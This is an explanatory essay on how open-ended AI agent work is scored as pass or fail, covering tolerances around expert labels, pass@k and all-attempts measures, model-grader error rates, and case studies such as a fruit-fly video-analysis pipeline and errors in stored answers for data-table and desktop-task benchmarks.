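# Pass/fail scoring of open-ended AI agent work against expert labels and human performance

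## How an agent's work is turned into a pass or a fail

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, files or a web browser. Agents now write reports, analyse images, repair software and carry out research projects. Most of this work has no single right answer. Two good reports on the same question, for example, will differ in almost every sentence. The academics, companies and government institutes that evaluate agents still often reduce each piece of work to a pass or a fail, and publish the share of passes as a measure of what the agent can do. They decide whether the work passes by comparing it with something people have produced, such as a specialist's own answers. A benchmark is a set of tasks scored by a fixed method of this kind.

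The public usually sees a benchmark's result as a single percentage. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that decisions about funding, regulation and safety increasingly rest on such numbers. Each number depends on the agent's performance and on choices about what to measure, whose work to compare the agent's with, and how closely the two must match for the agent to pass.

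### From output to verdict

Biologists who grow nerve cells from stem cells have to count cells in microscope images, often thousands of them. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 image-analysis tasks, gives this job to agents. Its counting task has 21 images, with between 0 and 141 cells in each. In each run (one attempt by an agent at one task), the agent picks its own method and must produce one table per image, listing the position of every cell.

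The outcome score depends only on those output tables. A run that writes no file with the right name scores zero, however good its analysis. The scoring software calculates a quantity from each table, here the number of cells. Pan and colleagues first match each reported position to a human mark within 10 pixels, because in a bare count ten false detections would cancel out ten missed cells. The software then compares the agent's count with the human count for the same image.

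BIABench reports a graded score between 0 and 1 and does not convert it into a pass or a fail. On the counting task, seven combinations of a model with a harness (the software through which a model uses its tools) scored between 0.39 and 0.83. Marking each image as a pass or a fail requires a pass mark. *CellFMCount* (Mohammed, Fonder and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset the 21 images come from, reports one for neural networks that count cells. The biologists who worked with the team would accept a count only if it fell within 5% of the human count. This 5% is the tolerance, the furthest an output can be from the human answer and still pass. If people counted 100 cells, any count from 95 to 105 passes.

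This simple rule is oddly strict on images with few cells. In an image with fewer than 20 cells, one cell is more than 5% of the total, so only the exact count passes, while in the image with 141 cells an agent can be off by seven and still pass. Scoring the whole task also requires a rule for how many of the 21 images must pass.

### Three kinds of human standard

The human counts in CellFMCount are expert labels, meaning answers or annotations that a specialist supplies and the evaluator treats as correct. "Expert" is used broadly here, since trained graduate and undergraduate students did the labeling. They placed a dot on every cell nucleus, and a graduate student experienced in cell analysis checked each undergraduate's work.

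A 5% tolerance around one person's labels can be smaller than the disagreement between competent people. *Evaluation of a commercial AI-assisted cell counting software for dopaminergic neurons* includes a small test in which three people counted neurons in the same mouse images three times, a week apart. On images from one mouse, the expert found 248, 246 and 246 cells, while one of the two less experienced counters found 232, 234 and 250. If the label is the expert's average and the tolerance is 5%, that counter fails twice and then passes. The other less experienced counter would have passed all three times on this mouse and failed all three times on a second one. Images from two mice prove little about counting in general, but a larger comparison points the same way. In *Robust and accurate quantification of biomarkers of immune cells in lung cancer*, four people counted immune cells in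 64 images. The middle half of one observer's counts ranged from level with the group's average to 16% above it, and the middle half of another's ranged from 12% below to about level.

A reference solution is a finished piece of human work with which the evaluator compares the agent's output. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published biology studies and compared the agents' tables with those the original scientists had published. A scientist could choose a different, valid method and get a different table, so Koch and colleagues tell the agent which methods to use. They acknowledge that the benchmark therefore does not test whether an agent can decide which analysis to run. Any mistake in the published table also becomes part of the standard.

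Software gave every table a graded score from 0 to 1. Experts rated 25 of the agents' tables from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant that any differences left the main biological conclusion intact. The tables rated 4 or more had an average graded score of 0.80, so 0.80 became the pass mark. Unless all of those tables scored exactly 0.80, some must have scored lower, and they fail even though the experts found them acceptable. Rejecting sound work in this way is called a false fail, and accepting unsound work is called a false pass.

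Evaluators can also compare an agent with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people who attempt the same task under stated conditions. For cell counting, an evaluator would give the 21 images to several biologists, record how far each one's counts are from the labels, and require the agent to do as well. The lung cancer study did roughly this with its four observers and found that a neural network's counts fell within the spread of theirs. Pan and colleagues have no such baseline. They assume that human experts could in theory score almost perfectly, but the repeated counts above give reason to doubt this for cell counting. Baselines are expensive, though, and their meaning depends on who took part, how long they had and what tools they could use.

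### Four ways to make scoring stricter

The most obvious way to make fewer images pass is to raise the pass mark, for instance by cutting the tolerance from 5% to 2%. The agent's output stays the same.

An evaluator can also require a run to meet more criteria. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested agents that operate an X-ray microscope. In one test, the agent must report the three dimensions of a plastic block, and the accepted answers are 29 mm give or take 1 mm for two of them and 2 mm for the third. In another, it must count the large defects inside the block, and only five is accepted. Many of the tests also check the agent's conduct, such as which tools it called. Each added criterion gives a run another way to fail, so it can only lower the pass rate, and some criteria have little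 to do with quality. Single-agent systems often failed because they completed the task without calling the exact tool, or following the exact breakdown into steps, that the test required.

A rule can also be strict because of how many inputs the agent must get right. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of the 21 images right, independently of the others, so it averages about 20 correct images per run. It passes almost every time if the rule requires 80% of the images, but in only about a third of its runs if the rule requires all 21 (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34).

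The remaining way is to repeat the whole task. Three measures are in common use:

- pass@1 is the probability that a single run passes.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at the same task passes.
- Success on all k attempts, often written pass^k, is the probability that every one of k runs passes.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to 2021 work on code generation by Chen and colleagues, and traces the measure that requires success on all k attempts to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues. If each run at a task passes independently with probability p, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and the probability of success on all k attempts equals p^k. With p = 0.6 and k = 3, the same agent, held to the same pass mark on each run, scores 93.6% on the first measure and 21.6% on the second.

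Because p is unknown, evaluators estimate both quantities from n runs of a task, c of which passed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the estimate of pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *WRIT* (2026) gives the estimate for success on all k attempts as C(c, k)/C(n, k). For example, if an agent passes two runs out of four, the runs form six possible pairs. Five pairs contain at least one pass, so pass@2 is 83%, and one pair contains two passes, so success on both attempts is 17%. The evaluator then averages each estimate over all tasks.

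Two very different agents can have the same average pass rate, or pass@1. Suppose one agent always passes 60% of the tasks and never passes the rest, while another has a 60% chance of passing any task on each attempt. Over three attempts, the first passes 60% of tasks at least once and the same 60% all three times. The second would be expected to pass 93.6% at least once and 21.6% all three times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports such differences among current models, which attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, passing 93.89% of tasks at least once, but it passed only 17.60% on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of success on all 20 attempts, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on that measure but fifth on pass@1.

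Pass@k measures whether an agent can do a task at all, which matters for early warning. It overstates the agent's usefulness to someone who needs the result, unless that person can tell the good run from the bad ones, and often nobody can. When Pan and colleagues took the best of three runs per task, five of their six agents scored within 0.04 of one another, while the agents' worst runs differed by 0.18. Without the human labels, neither run time nor a separate score for the quality of the method distinguished the good runs from the bad. A biologist who doesn't know the true count therefore couldn't tell which of the three runs to use, even if the task counted as a pass under pass@3.

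### Errors in the scoring

Even when a scoring rule is good, its application is often unreliable. Many benchmarks use a model grader, an AI model that decides whether an output meets the criteria. Model graders make mistakes, as do human graders and automatic tests.

Suppose that a share s of an agent's runs is sound. The scoring passes a sound run with probability a and an unsound run with probability b. Sound runs then add a·s to the pass rate and unsound runs add b·(1−s), which gives

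observed pass rate = a·s + b·(1−s).

Epidemiologists use the same equation for a diagnostic test that misses some patients and alarms some healthy people; *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in a few lines. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. With a = 0.85 and b = 0.15 it gives these results:

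| Sound runs (s) | Passes from sound runs | Passes from unsound runs | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 51% | 6% | 57% |
| 95% | 80.75% | 0.75% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 0% | 85% |

An agent that never does sound work still scores 15%, and a flawless one can be expected to score only 85%. Grading error raises the scores of agents whose real rate is below b/(1 − a + b), here 50%, and lowers the scores of those above it. It also shrinks the differences between agents. The formula can be rewritten as b + (a−b)·s, so the gap between two agents' scores is the real gap multiplied by a−b. In the table, a real gap of 35 points between 60% and 95% appears as 24.5 points, which is 35 times 0.70. As agents improve, grading error accounts for a larger share of the difference between their scores and 100%.

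Pan and colleagues measured both error rates for the model grader that judges method in their benchmark. An expert cell biologist judged the same runs without seeing the grader's decisions. On the 922 criteria that both decided, the grader passed 93% of those the expert passed and 27% of those the expert failed. At these error rates, a difference between two agents' pass rates shrinks to about two thirds of what the expert would find. The grader's overall pass rate was only two points higher than the expert's, because the expert had passed roughly three quarters of the criteria, close to the rate at which the two errors cancel. For an agent that meets 40% of the criteria, the same grader would pass about 53%.

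An evaluator who knows a and b can calculate s by subtracting b from the observed rate and dividing the result by a−b. For an observed rate of 57%, s is 0.42/0.70, or 60%. The evaluator has to estimate a and b from a sample that humans have graded, and a small a−b magnifies any error in those estimates. If a equals b, the verdicts are unrelated to quality and s can't be calculated from them.

A harder problem arises when a and b differ between agents. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one model grade two others' answers to biology questions. The difference a−b was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one model's error rates to both could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Even raw pass rates can mislead. In a made-up example, the scoring passes 85% of sound work from two agents, but 15% of the first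 agent's unsound work and 35% of the second's, perhaps because the second agent's mistakes look more polished. If 60% of the first agent's runs and 55% of the second's are sound, the observed pass rates are 57% and 62.5%, so the weaker agent scores higher.

### What a cut throws away

Medical statisticians have long studied the effects of splitting a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, into "high" and "low". *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) calls the practice a bad idea in its subtitle and warns of a considerable loss of statistical power, the ability to detect a real effect. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) reports that splitting at the median loses as much power as discarding a third of the data. In a study of liver disease, a model that used a continuous blood measurement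 explained 31% more of the variation than one that split the measurement at the median.

These figures concern measurements that researchers use to predict an outcome, whereas an agent's score is itself the outcome, so the exact sizes may not carry over, but the mechanism does. If the human count is 100 and the tolerance is 5%, an agent that reports 95 passes and one that reports 94 fails, though the two counts are practically equal. An agent that reports 10 gets the same verdict as the one that reports 94. The loss also depends on where the pass mark is set. If it is so high that nearly every run fails, the verdicts can hardly separate one agent from another, even when the graded scores differ widely.

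Applying a pass mark can even change how systems rank. Among the neural networks that Mohammed and colleagues tested, CSRNet and MAN were each off by 9% on average, and they passed 38.55% and 42.55% of the images respectively. SAM-Counter had a larger average error, 11%, but passed more of the images, 48.73%. Both rankings are valid, because an average reflects the size of every miss, while a pass mark treats a miss of 6% and one of 60% alike.

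Altman and Royston warn most strongly against trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the most convincing result, because this exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes spurious findings more likely. An evaluator who chooses a pass mark after seeing the agents' scores runs the same risk.

Evaluators still convert graded scores into passes and fails, partly because anyone can understand "48% of the tables passed", while a concordance coefficient of 0.71 means little outside statistics. Another reason is that verdicts can be averaged over different kinds of task. The 138 tables and lists in BixBench3 include gene lists, matrices of measurements and labels for cell types, each with its own metric. Marking each item as a pass or a fail lets Koch and colleagues report that the best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48 across the 20 tasks. However, this average makes sense only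 if a pass mark of 0.80 demands about as much of a gene list as of a matrix, and 25 expert ratings are too few to settle that. A third reason is that some summary measures require pass/fail verdicts, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability.

Gupta and Chandwani (2026) argue in *LH-Bench* that pass/fail scoring is too weak to rank agents on subjective office work and too coarse to explain their failures, so they use scales from 1 to 5. But graders can disagree on graded scores. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the paper's model graders reached only a moderate 0.46 when another model had written the scoring guide, and 0.60 when experts had written it.

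The most practical reason for a pass mark is that users often have to decide whether to accept the work. A biologist with 21 tables from an agent will either use the counts or redo them. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, notes that doctors need categories to make decisions but statistical analysis does not. An evaluator can likewise compare agents on the graded scores and apply the pass mark only where someone has to act on the answer.

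## Tracking flies in video, with a pass mark set near the scientist's own score

Neuroscientists can use light to switch on chosen neurons in a fruit fly, a technique called optogenetics, and film how the fly's behavior changes. Turning the video into a finding takes a series of programs, and a specialist may need months to write one of them. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can do this work. It splits an existing analysis into seven stages, from tracking flies in raw video to testing whether the light changes how long each foot stays on the ground. The pass marks are meant to show whether a scientist would trust the agent's program enough to use it in place of their own.

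The four agents were Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and each of the two models in a third harness, Terminus-2. Each agent attempted each stage three times, for a total of 84 runs. In 12 further runs, Claude Code and Codex had to build the whole pipeline. The agents developed their programs on a small sample, often three videos, and the programs then had to work on data the agents had never seen, often 44 videos.

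### Two rules for passing

For body tracking, keypoint tracking and the detection of walking, people have labeled some of the data by hand. Horstmann and colleagues score the agent's program and the scientist's program against the same labels. The agent passes if

score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist),

where ε is the tolerance. If the scientist's program scores 0.90 and ε is 0.05, the agent needs 0.855. An agent that beats the scientist always passes.

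Registration, feature computation and the statistical tests have no hand labels, so the scientist's output is the reference solution. The agent passes if none of its values differs from the scientist's by more than ε. An agent that improves on the scientist gets no credit for it, and fails if the improvement moves any value by more than ε. The remaining stage, gait segmentation, combines the two rules.

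The scientist's score mostly comes from published software that specialists have used for years. The baseline for body tracking, for example, is a 2009 program called Ctrax.

| Stage | What the program produces | Compared with | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Position and identity of every fly in every frame | Hand-corrected tracks | Tracking accuracy at least equal to the baseline's |
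| Registration | The same positions in millimeters from the arena's center | Scientist's output | Several limits, such as an arena center within 5 pixels |
| Keypoint tracking | Positions of 21 points on each fly's body | Hand labels | Error at most 1.5 times the scientist's |
| Feature computation | 16 measures of movement, such as speed | Scientist's output | For most features, an average error within 1% of the feature's standard deviation |
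| Walking classification | Whether a fly is walking in each frame | Hand labels | Balanced accuracy at least 95% of the scientist's |
| Gait segmentation | Whether each leg is on the ground | Scientist's output | Agreement at least 95% of the scientist's own agreement with hand labels |
| Statistical comparison | Significance tests for 10 fly strains | Scientist's results | Every verdict correct |

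Tracking accuracy falls with every missed fly, false detection and swapped identity. Balanced accuracy is the average of the program's accuracy on walking frames and its accuracy on non-walking frames, so a program can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

When the evaluation scores each video separately, the program must also pass on at least 95% of the videos, so with 44 videos it can fail on at most two. Horstmann and colleagues give an intermediate grade to a program that passes on average but misses the 95% threshold. The counts below treat that grade as a fail.

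The statistical stage has 60 yes-or-no verdicts, one for each combination of ten strains, two walking speeds and three significance levels. One wrong verdict fails the run, but a verdict that differs from the scientist's still counts as correct if the two p-values are within 10% of each other. For example, the agent's verdict at the 0.05 level counts as correct if its p-value is 0.052 and the scientist's is 0.048.

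### One keypoint model at two tolerances

A later stage calculates leg speed from the keypoints, so a few large errors can do more damage than many small ones. The error measure therefore gives large errors extra weight. For each of the 21 keypoints, the evaluators compute the 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th and 97.5th percentiles of the distance between predicted and labeled positions. They average those five numbers, then average across the keypoints.

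Suppose a model's five percentiles, averaged over the points, are 0.5, 0.8, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8 pixels. Its error is their mean, 1.5 pixels. The model passes because its error is below the pass mark of 1.7 pixels, which is 1.5 times the scientist's error of about 1.13 pixels. Horstmann and colleagues also divide the permitted error by the actual error to get a graded score, where 1 is just enough to pass. This model's score is 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13.

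The published scores imply that halving the tolerance lowers the limit from 1.5 to 1.2 times the scientist's error, rather than to the 1.25 that halving the 50% margin would give. The formula above assumes that higher scores are better, so an error has to be inverted first, and the limit becomes 1/(1 − ε) times the scientist's error. The normal limit of 1.5 corresponds to ε = 1/3. At half that tolerance (ε = 1/6), the limit is 1.2 times, or about 1.36 pixels, and the same model scores 0.91 and fails. At double the tolerance (ε = 2/3), the limit is three times the scientist's error, or 3.4 pixels. Doubling the tolerance therefore changes the limit much more than halving it does.

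### Results by stage and end to end

At the normal tolerance, 48 of the 84 single-stage runs passed. Walking classification had the most passes, with 11 out of 12, followed by feature computation with 10 and keypoint tracking with 9. Registration and the statistical comparison had 8 each, gait segmentation had 2, and body tracking had none.

The failures in body tracking don't depend on the exact pass mark. The graded score is the baseline's error divided by the agent's, and the four agents averaged between 0.005 and 0.044, meaning their errors were more than 20 times the baseline's. The agents had no labels for this stage and no metric to optimize, so they had to judge the quality of their own tracks, which they did badly. In six of the eight runs that Horstmann and colleagues could analyze, the agent submitted a worse version than one it had already made.

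In keypoint tracking, by contrast, the instructions included the target of 1.7 pixels. An earlier version left it out, and the agents' models tended to be poor. After the target was added, the agents checked their progress against it. Part of the difference between stages may therefore come from whether the agent knew the pass mark or could measure how far it was from reaching it.

A pass/fail verdict also doesn't show how good a passing run was or how close a failing one came. The scores for walking classification imply that the scientist's program had a balanced accuracy of about 0.89, which puts the pass mark at about 0.84. Claude Code's programs averaged about 0.93, clearly better than the scientist's, but a program at 0.85 would also have passed. In the statistical comparison, two of the three runs by GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 failed despite getting nine of the ten strains entirely right.

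Horstmann and colleagues tested the whole pipeline with two sets of instructions. The short version gave the raw data and the scientific goal, and the long version added instructions for every stage. None of the 12 runs passed the final statistical comparison, although the same two agents had passed it in four of six attempts as a separate stage. With the long instructions, passes fell from six out of six to one in keypoint tracking, from five to one in registration, and from five to three in walking classification.

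The evaluators test these three stages independently of the agent's earlier work, so inherited errors can't explain the fall. Some of the fall came from carelessness about format. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking models broke the interface specified in the instructions, and the evaluators couldn't run them. The agents also built simpler models than they had for the separate stages.

Errors from earlier stages contributed to the failures in the final stage. When Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' body tracks with correct ones, all six final analyses still failed. When they supplied correct inputs from every earlier stage, three of the six passed.

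### Doubling and halving the tolerance

To find out how much the results depended on the chosen tolerances, Horstmann and colleagues graded the same submissions again with every tolerance halved and then doubled. They report that across all 96 runs, 92% of verdicts stayed the same when the tolerance doubled and 88% when it halved, and conclude that their main results are robust. (The percentages fit the 120 verdicts in their table, since each end-to-end run with the long instructions received verdicts on five stages.)

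The totals conceal large shifts in individual stages. These are the passes in the single-stage runs, out of 12 per stage:

| Stage | Half the tolerance | Normal tolerance | Double the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Registration | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Keypoint tracking | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Feature computation | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Walking classification | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Gait segmentation | 0 | 2 | 8 |
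| Statistical comparison | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| All stages | 35 of 84 | 48 of 84 | 56 of 84 |

The overall pass rate is 42% at half the normal tolerance, 57% at the normal tolerance and 67% at double. These rates look less stable than the 88% and 92% because a stricter tolerance can only turn passes into fails, and the 88% includes runs that had already failed and so couldn't change. Of the 48 runs that passed at the normal tolerance, 13 (27%) failed at half of it. Of the 36 that failed, 8 (22%) passed at double.

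Feature computation goes from nearly solved to never solved, though the agents' graded scores barely change (Claude Code's average falls from 1.855 to 1.761). A run must meet all 15 criteria to pass this stage. The scores are consistent with two features having errors between half the tolerance and the full tolerance, and the other features having errors well within it. Claude Code and Codex had the same average score, with almost no variation between runs, so their programs probably differed from the scientist's in the same small way. For most features, the two tolerances are 1% and 0.5% of a standard deviation. Regrading can't show whether a difference that small would ever change a biological conclusion.

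The published verdicts for keypoint tracking and walking classification may contain errors. They are identical at all three tolerances, including in the end-to-end runs, and don't always match the published scores. In Codex's end-to-end runs, the mean and standard deviation for keypoint tracking imply scores of 0, 0 and 0.74. Doubling the tolerance raises 0.74 to 1.48, above the 1 needed to pass, but the table still lists all three runs as fails. The true shares of unchanged verdicts are therefore probably a little below 92% and 88%.

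### When a better method could fail

Gait segmentation divides each leg's movement into stance, when the foot is on the ground, and swing, when it is in the air. People labeled a small number of frames by hand, and the agents received these labels to tune their programs. However, the evaluators compared the agents' output on new videos with the output of the scientist's algorithm. They used the hand labels only to set the pass mark, which is 95% of the algorithm's agreement with those labels.

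The scores at the three tolerances imply that the algorithm agreed with the hand labels about 94% of the time. An agent therefore had to agree with the algorithm about 89.3% of the time. (The actual measure gives each stretch of swing or stance equal weight, but simple percentages of frames are enough to show the problem.)

An agent could label 95 of 100 frames correctly, one more than the scientist's algorithm, and still fail. If its five errors fell on different frames from the algorithm's six, the two would disagree on 11 frames and agree on 89. Another agent could pass with only 84 correct frames if it repeated all six of the algorithm's errors and made ten others, because it would agree with the algorithm on 90 frames.

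An accurate program could fail in less contrived cases too. If a second program were also right 94% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the algorithm's, the two would agree on 88.7% of frames (0.94² + 0.06²), just short of the pass mark. Codex's average agreement was about 88.5%, and all three of its runs failed. This doesn't show that Codex's programs were as good as the scientist's, since two methods usually make errors on some of the same frames, which raises their agreement. But the comparison can't rule that out, while scoring the programs against hand labels on the new videos could. For the same reason, it's hard to interpret the rise from 2 passes to 8 when the tolerance is doubled and the pass mark drops to about 85%. The additional passes may be sloppy programs, or sound ones that differ from the algorithm.

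### Mistakes in the standard

Horstmann and colleagues found several mistakes in the scientist's own work, some of them by following up on the agents' failures. In registration, agents kept failing on particular videos, and the evaluators found that the reference for those videos had flipped coordinates. In feature computation, they found a bug in the scientist's code for handling angles, and errors in the written feature definitions that several rounds of peer review had missed. Benchmarks with a stored answer for every question have the same weakness, as the next section describes.

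Some criteria were too strict. Two of the features are solutions to a small optimization problem, finding the values that best reproduce the movement of the fly's body between frames. Agents consistently failed on both. The evaluators concluded that the test was wrong and stopped comparing the values directly. The revised test checks that the agent's solution reproduces the movement about as well as the scientist's, with an allowance of 0.001, so a different solution can pass and a better one always does. A third feature is the absolute value of a fourth, and the revised test compares it with the agent's own value for the fourth so that one discrepancy isn't counted twice.

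In the statistical comparison, the scientist's code excluded any foot contact that wasn't entirely within a light-on or light-off period. The instructions didn't include this step and the agents tended not to do it, so the evaluators removed it from the reference. For registration, the original instructions required agents to list the tracks in a certain order, only to make the comparison easier. The evaluators dropped this requirement and wrote software that matches the tracks in any order.

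The revised tests for the optimization problem and for track order are a better remedy than a wider tolerance, because they accept valid alternatives without accepting larger errors. But investigating repeated failures mostly reveals faults that make sound work fail. No one has a reason to look for faults that let unsound work pass, because they produce no suspicious failures. Changing a standard after seeing how agents do on it also carries some risk, as does choosing a cutoff after seeing the data. Correcting flipped coordinates is uncontroversial, but relaxing a criterion needs a justification that would hold even if every agent had passed. The changes made here had such a justification.

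### How far experts disagree

Horstmann and colleagues suggest another way to set a tolerance, though they didn't use it. Two scientists would solve the same task independently, and the distance between their solutions would show how much variation is acceptable. This would have been particularly useful for gait segmentation. If two specialists' algorithms typically agree on 88% of frames, an agent at 88.5% is within the normal variation between specialists.

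Part of the difficulty is that each reference program can take months to write. Human disagreement can also be a very loose standard. In *Automated classification of bacterial cell sub-populations with convolutional neural networks*, five people counted the cells in 25 microscope images, and their counts varied on average 10.2 times as much as the neural network's. A tolerance as wide as their spread would accept programs far less consistent than that network. Experts may disagree because their methods legitimately differ or because they are tired or careless, and only the first is a good reason to tolerate the same variation in an agent.

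Zhang and Branson (2026) did measure disagreement on a related task in *Neurodata Without Boredom*. (Branson is also an author of the fly study.) They gave agents the data, code and text of eight papers on recordings from mouse brains, and asked them to convert each dataset into a common format and use it to train a decoder, a program that predicts the animal's behavior or details of its task from the activity of its neurons. Two agents each made three attempts at every dataset, 48 runs in total. The researchers wrote a reference solution for each dataset, and two people independently rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions on a five-level scale from "incorrect" to "better" than the reference.

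The two raters agree on 90% of decisions when their ratings are reduced to acceptable or not, but both found most decisions acceptable. The first rater objected to 159 and the second to 154, and they both objected to only 95. Raters who objected at random at these rates would still have agreed on 78% of decisions. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

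The disagreement matters more because Zhang and Branson count a run as an end-to-end success only if it has no unacceptable decisions. The raters differed on 123 decisions, or about 2.6 per run. Some of these concerned code efficiency, which doesn't count toward success, but two experts who agree on 90% of the details could still easily give opposite verdicts on a run.

Comparing only the final output with the reference could produce both false passes and false fails. One agent divided time so coarsely that a typical trial had about 12 time steps where the reference had 265. This removed much of the neural activity that the dataset was supposed to preserve, yet the decoder scored higher than it did on the reference data. The run would have wrongly passed on the decoder's score alone, although a separate comparison of the number of time steps revealed the difference. On another dataset, Codex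 recorded a variable in seconds where the reference used minutes. The instructions didn't specify a unit and the choice had no effect on the decoder, so a fail on that point was wrong. The outputs of 11 of the 48 runs matched the reference on every measure.

Zhang and Branson also tried model graders. A Claude grader without the reference solutions missed 114 of the 159 mistakes the first rater had found. With the references it missed only 45, but it objected to 20% of the decisions the first rater had accepted, whereas the second human rater objected to 5%. The model graders often rejected a solution for superficial differences from the reference. Using such graders with the references, Zhang and Branson found that newer models did better. Claude Opus 5 with improved instructions averaged 91%, but it still sometimes failed the task as a whole.

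### A cell count that may be off by 30

Horstmann and colleagues contrast their approach with that of *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a much broader benchmark. It has 102 programming tasks taken from 44 published papers in four fields, including chemistry and geography. Each task has its own pass mark. For instance, a model that predicts drug toxicity must score at least 0.77 on a standard measure of accuracy, and a map of fire stations in Toronto must get at least 60 points from a model grader.

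In one task the agent's program counts cells, and it passes if its average error is at most 30 cells per image. Horstmann and colleagues point out that some of the images contain as few as nine cells. A program could report 39 cells in such an image, or none, and stay within the limit. They add that Chen and colleagues don't document the reasons for their thresholds, and that this one differs from the criterion in *CellProfiler* (Carpenter, Jones and colleagues, 2006), the paper the images came from.

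Specialists in cell counting usually measure error in proportion to the count. The Broad Institute's *Benchmarking Methodology* divides the error on each image by the human count, or by the average count if several people counted. The dataset paper *IDCIA* (2024) suggests the 5% tolerance described in the previous section. A limit of 30 cells equals 5% only in an image with 600 cells. It allows an error of 30% with 100 cells and 333% with nine. Allowing an error of 5% or of one or two cells, whichever is larger, would avoid this and be less strict than the plain 5% rule on images with few cells.

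The threshold may have gone unnoticed because of how the work was divided. Nine graduate students wrote the tasks and the scripts that check for success. Nine specialists then reviewed each task's instructions, example program and more detailed rubric, but the published description of their review doesn't mention the numerical thresholds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judging only the output can be too strict, as when an agent gets every step right except the format, but the cell count shows that it can also be far too lenient.

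Horstmann and colleagues accept that a benchmark this broad may not be able to give every threshold the attention they gave to seven. They set their own tolerances in consultation with specialists, considering how much valid solutions vary and how errors affect later stages. Those numbers are also open to question, because they publish no calculation that leads to 1.5 times the error or to 95% of the accuracy. They do provide the regrading at other tolerances, which lets readers see where the choice matters.

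Reports of ScienceAgentBench scores don't usually include such regrading, and the differences between models can be small. When *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the benchmark, OpenAI's o3 came first with 33.3%, and GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for second with 30.4%. O3 passed 34 of the 102 tasks and the other two passed 31 each, a lead that three badly chosen thresholds could erase.

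## Data tables and desktop tasks checked against a stored answer

Some jobs seem to need no tolerance in scoring. When an agent finishes building a database table or changing a computer setting, the result is either right or wrong. Evaluators usually ignore the steps the agent took and use a script to compare the end state, meaning the tables, files and settings the agent leaves behind, with an answer stored in advance. An unusual method can therefore pass if it leads to the same result.

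But people have to write the instruction, the stored answer and the script, and recent audits found mistakes in all three. On one benchmark, correcting the mistakes changed which agent ranked first.

### Who wrote the answers

*ELT-Bench* (2025) tests agents on data pipelines. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must copy raw data from sources such as databases and files into a data warehouse, then write code that turns the data into the tables the task describes. The tasks require 203 tables in total, with about 12 columns each. A script checks each table, which passes only if every column matches the stored answer. *ELT-Bench* started from existing queries, some from an older benchmark, BIRD, and some from the data company Fivetran. Its creators checked and corrected these queries and ran every pipeline by hand.

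BIRD and Spider 2.0 test a narrower skill called text-to-SQL, translating a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The script runs the agent's query and a stored query on the same database, and the agent passes if the results match. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports that BIRD's annotators worked double-blind and experts then reviewed their queries. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second.

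The best-known benchmark for desktop work is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks in programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. To score a task, one function fetches the relevant part of the end state, such as the browser's cookies, and another checks whether it is correct, for example whether Amazon's cookies are gone. Nine computer science students, all of them authors, spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks and the 134 checking functions. Two authors who hadn't worked on a task then attempted it and reported any problems.

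These were serious efforts by the standards of the field, which makes the audits' results more worrying.

### A correct table that fails

Suppose an agent has to list each shop's return rate and whether the shop is open. The third shop, Cork, has had no orders yet, so it has no return rate. The stored answer is:

| shop | return_rate | is_open |
|---|---|---|
| Avon | 12.5 | 1 |
| Bath | 33.33 | 0 |
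| Cork | (empty) | 1 |

The agent produces this:

| is_open | shop | return_rate |
|---|---|---|
| true | Cork | (empty) |
| false | Bath | 0.333333 |
| true | Avon | 0.125 |

A script that compares the cells as text, position by position, rejects the table, although every fact in it is right. A type-aware comparison accounts for the type of value in each column. It matches columns by name and rows by shop, treats "true" and 1 as equal, and allows numbers to differ by a small amount, say 0.01. Because a rate can be a fraction or a percentage, it also tests whether one column is 100 times the other. Bath's rate becomes 33.3333, which is within 0.01 of 33.33, and the table passes.

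Wrong tables still fail. If the agent divided by the wrong total and got 0.34 for Bath, the result is 0.67 away from the stored value. If it dropped shops without orders when combining the source tables, Cork's row is missing, and reformatting the table won't restore it.

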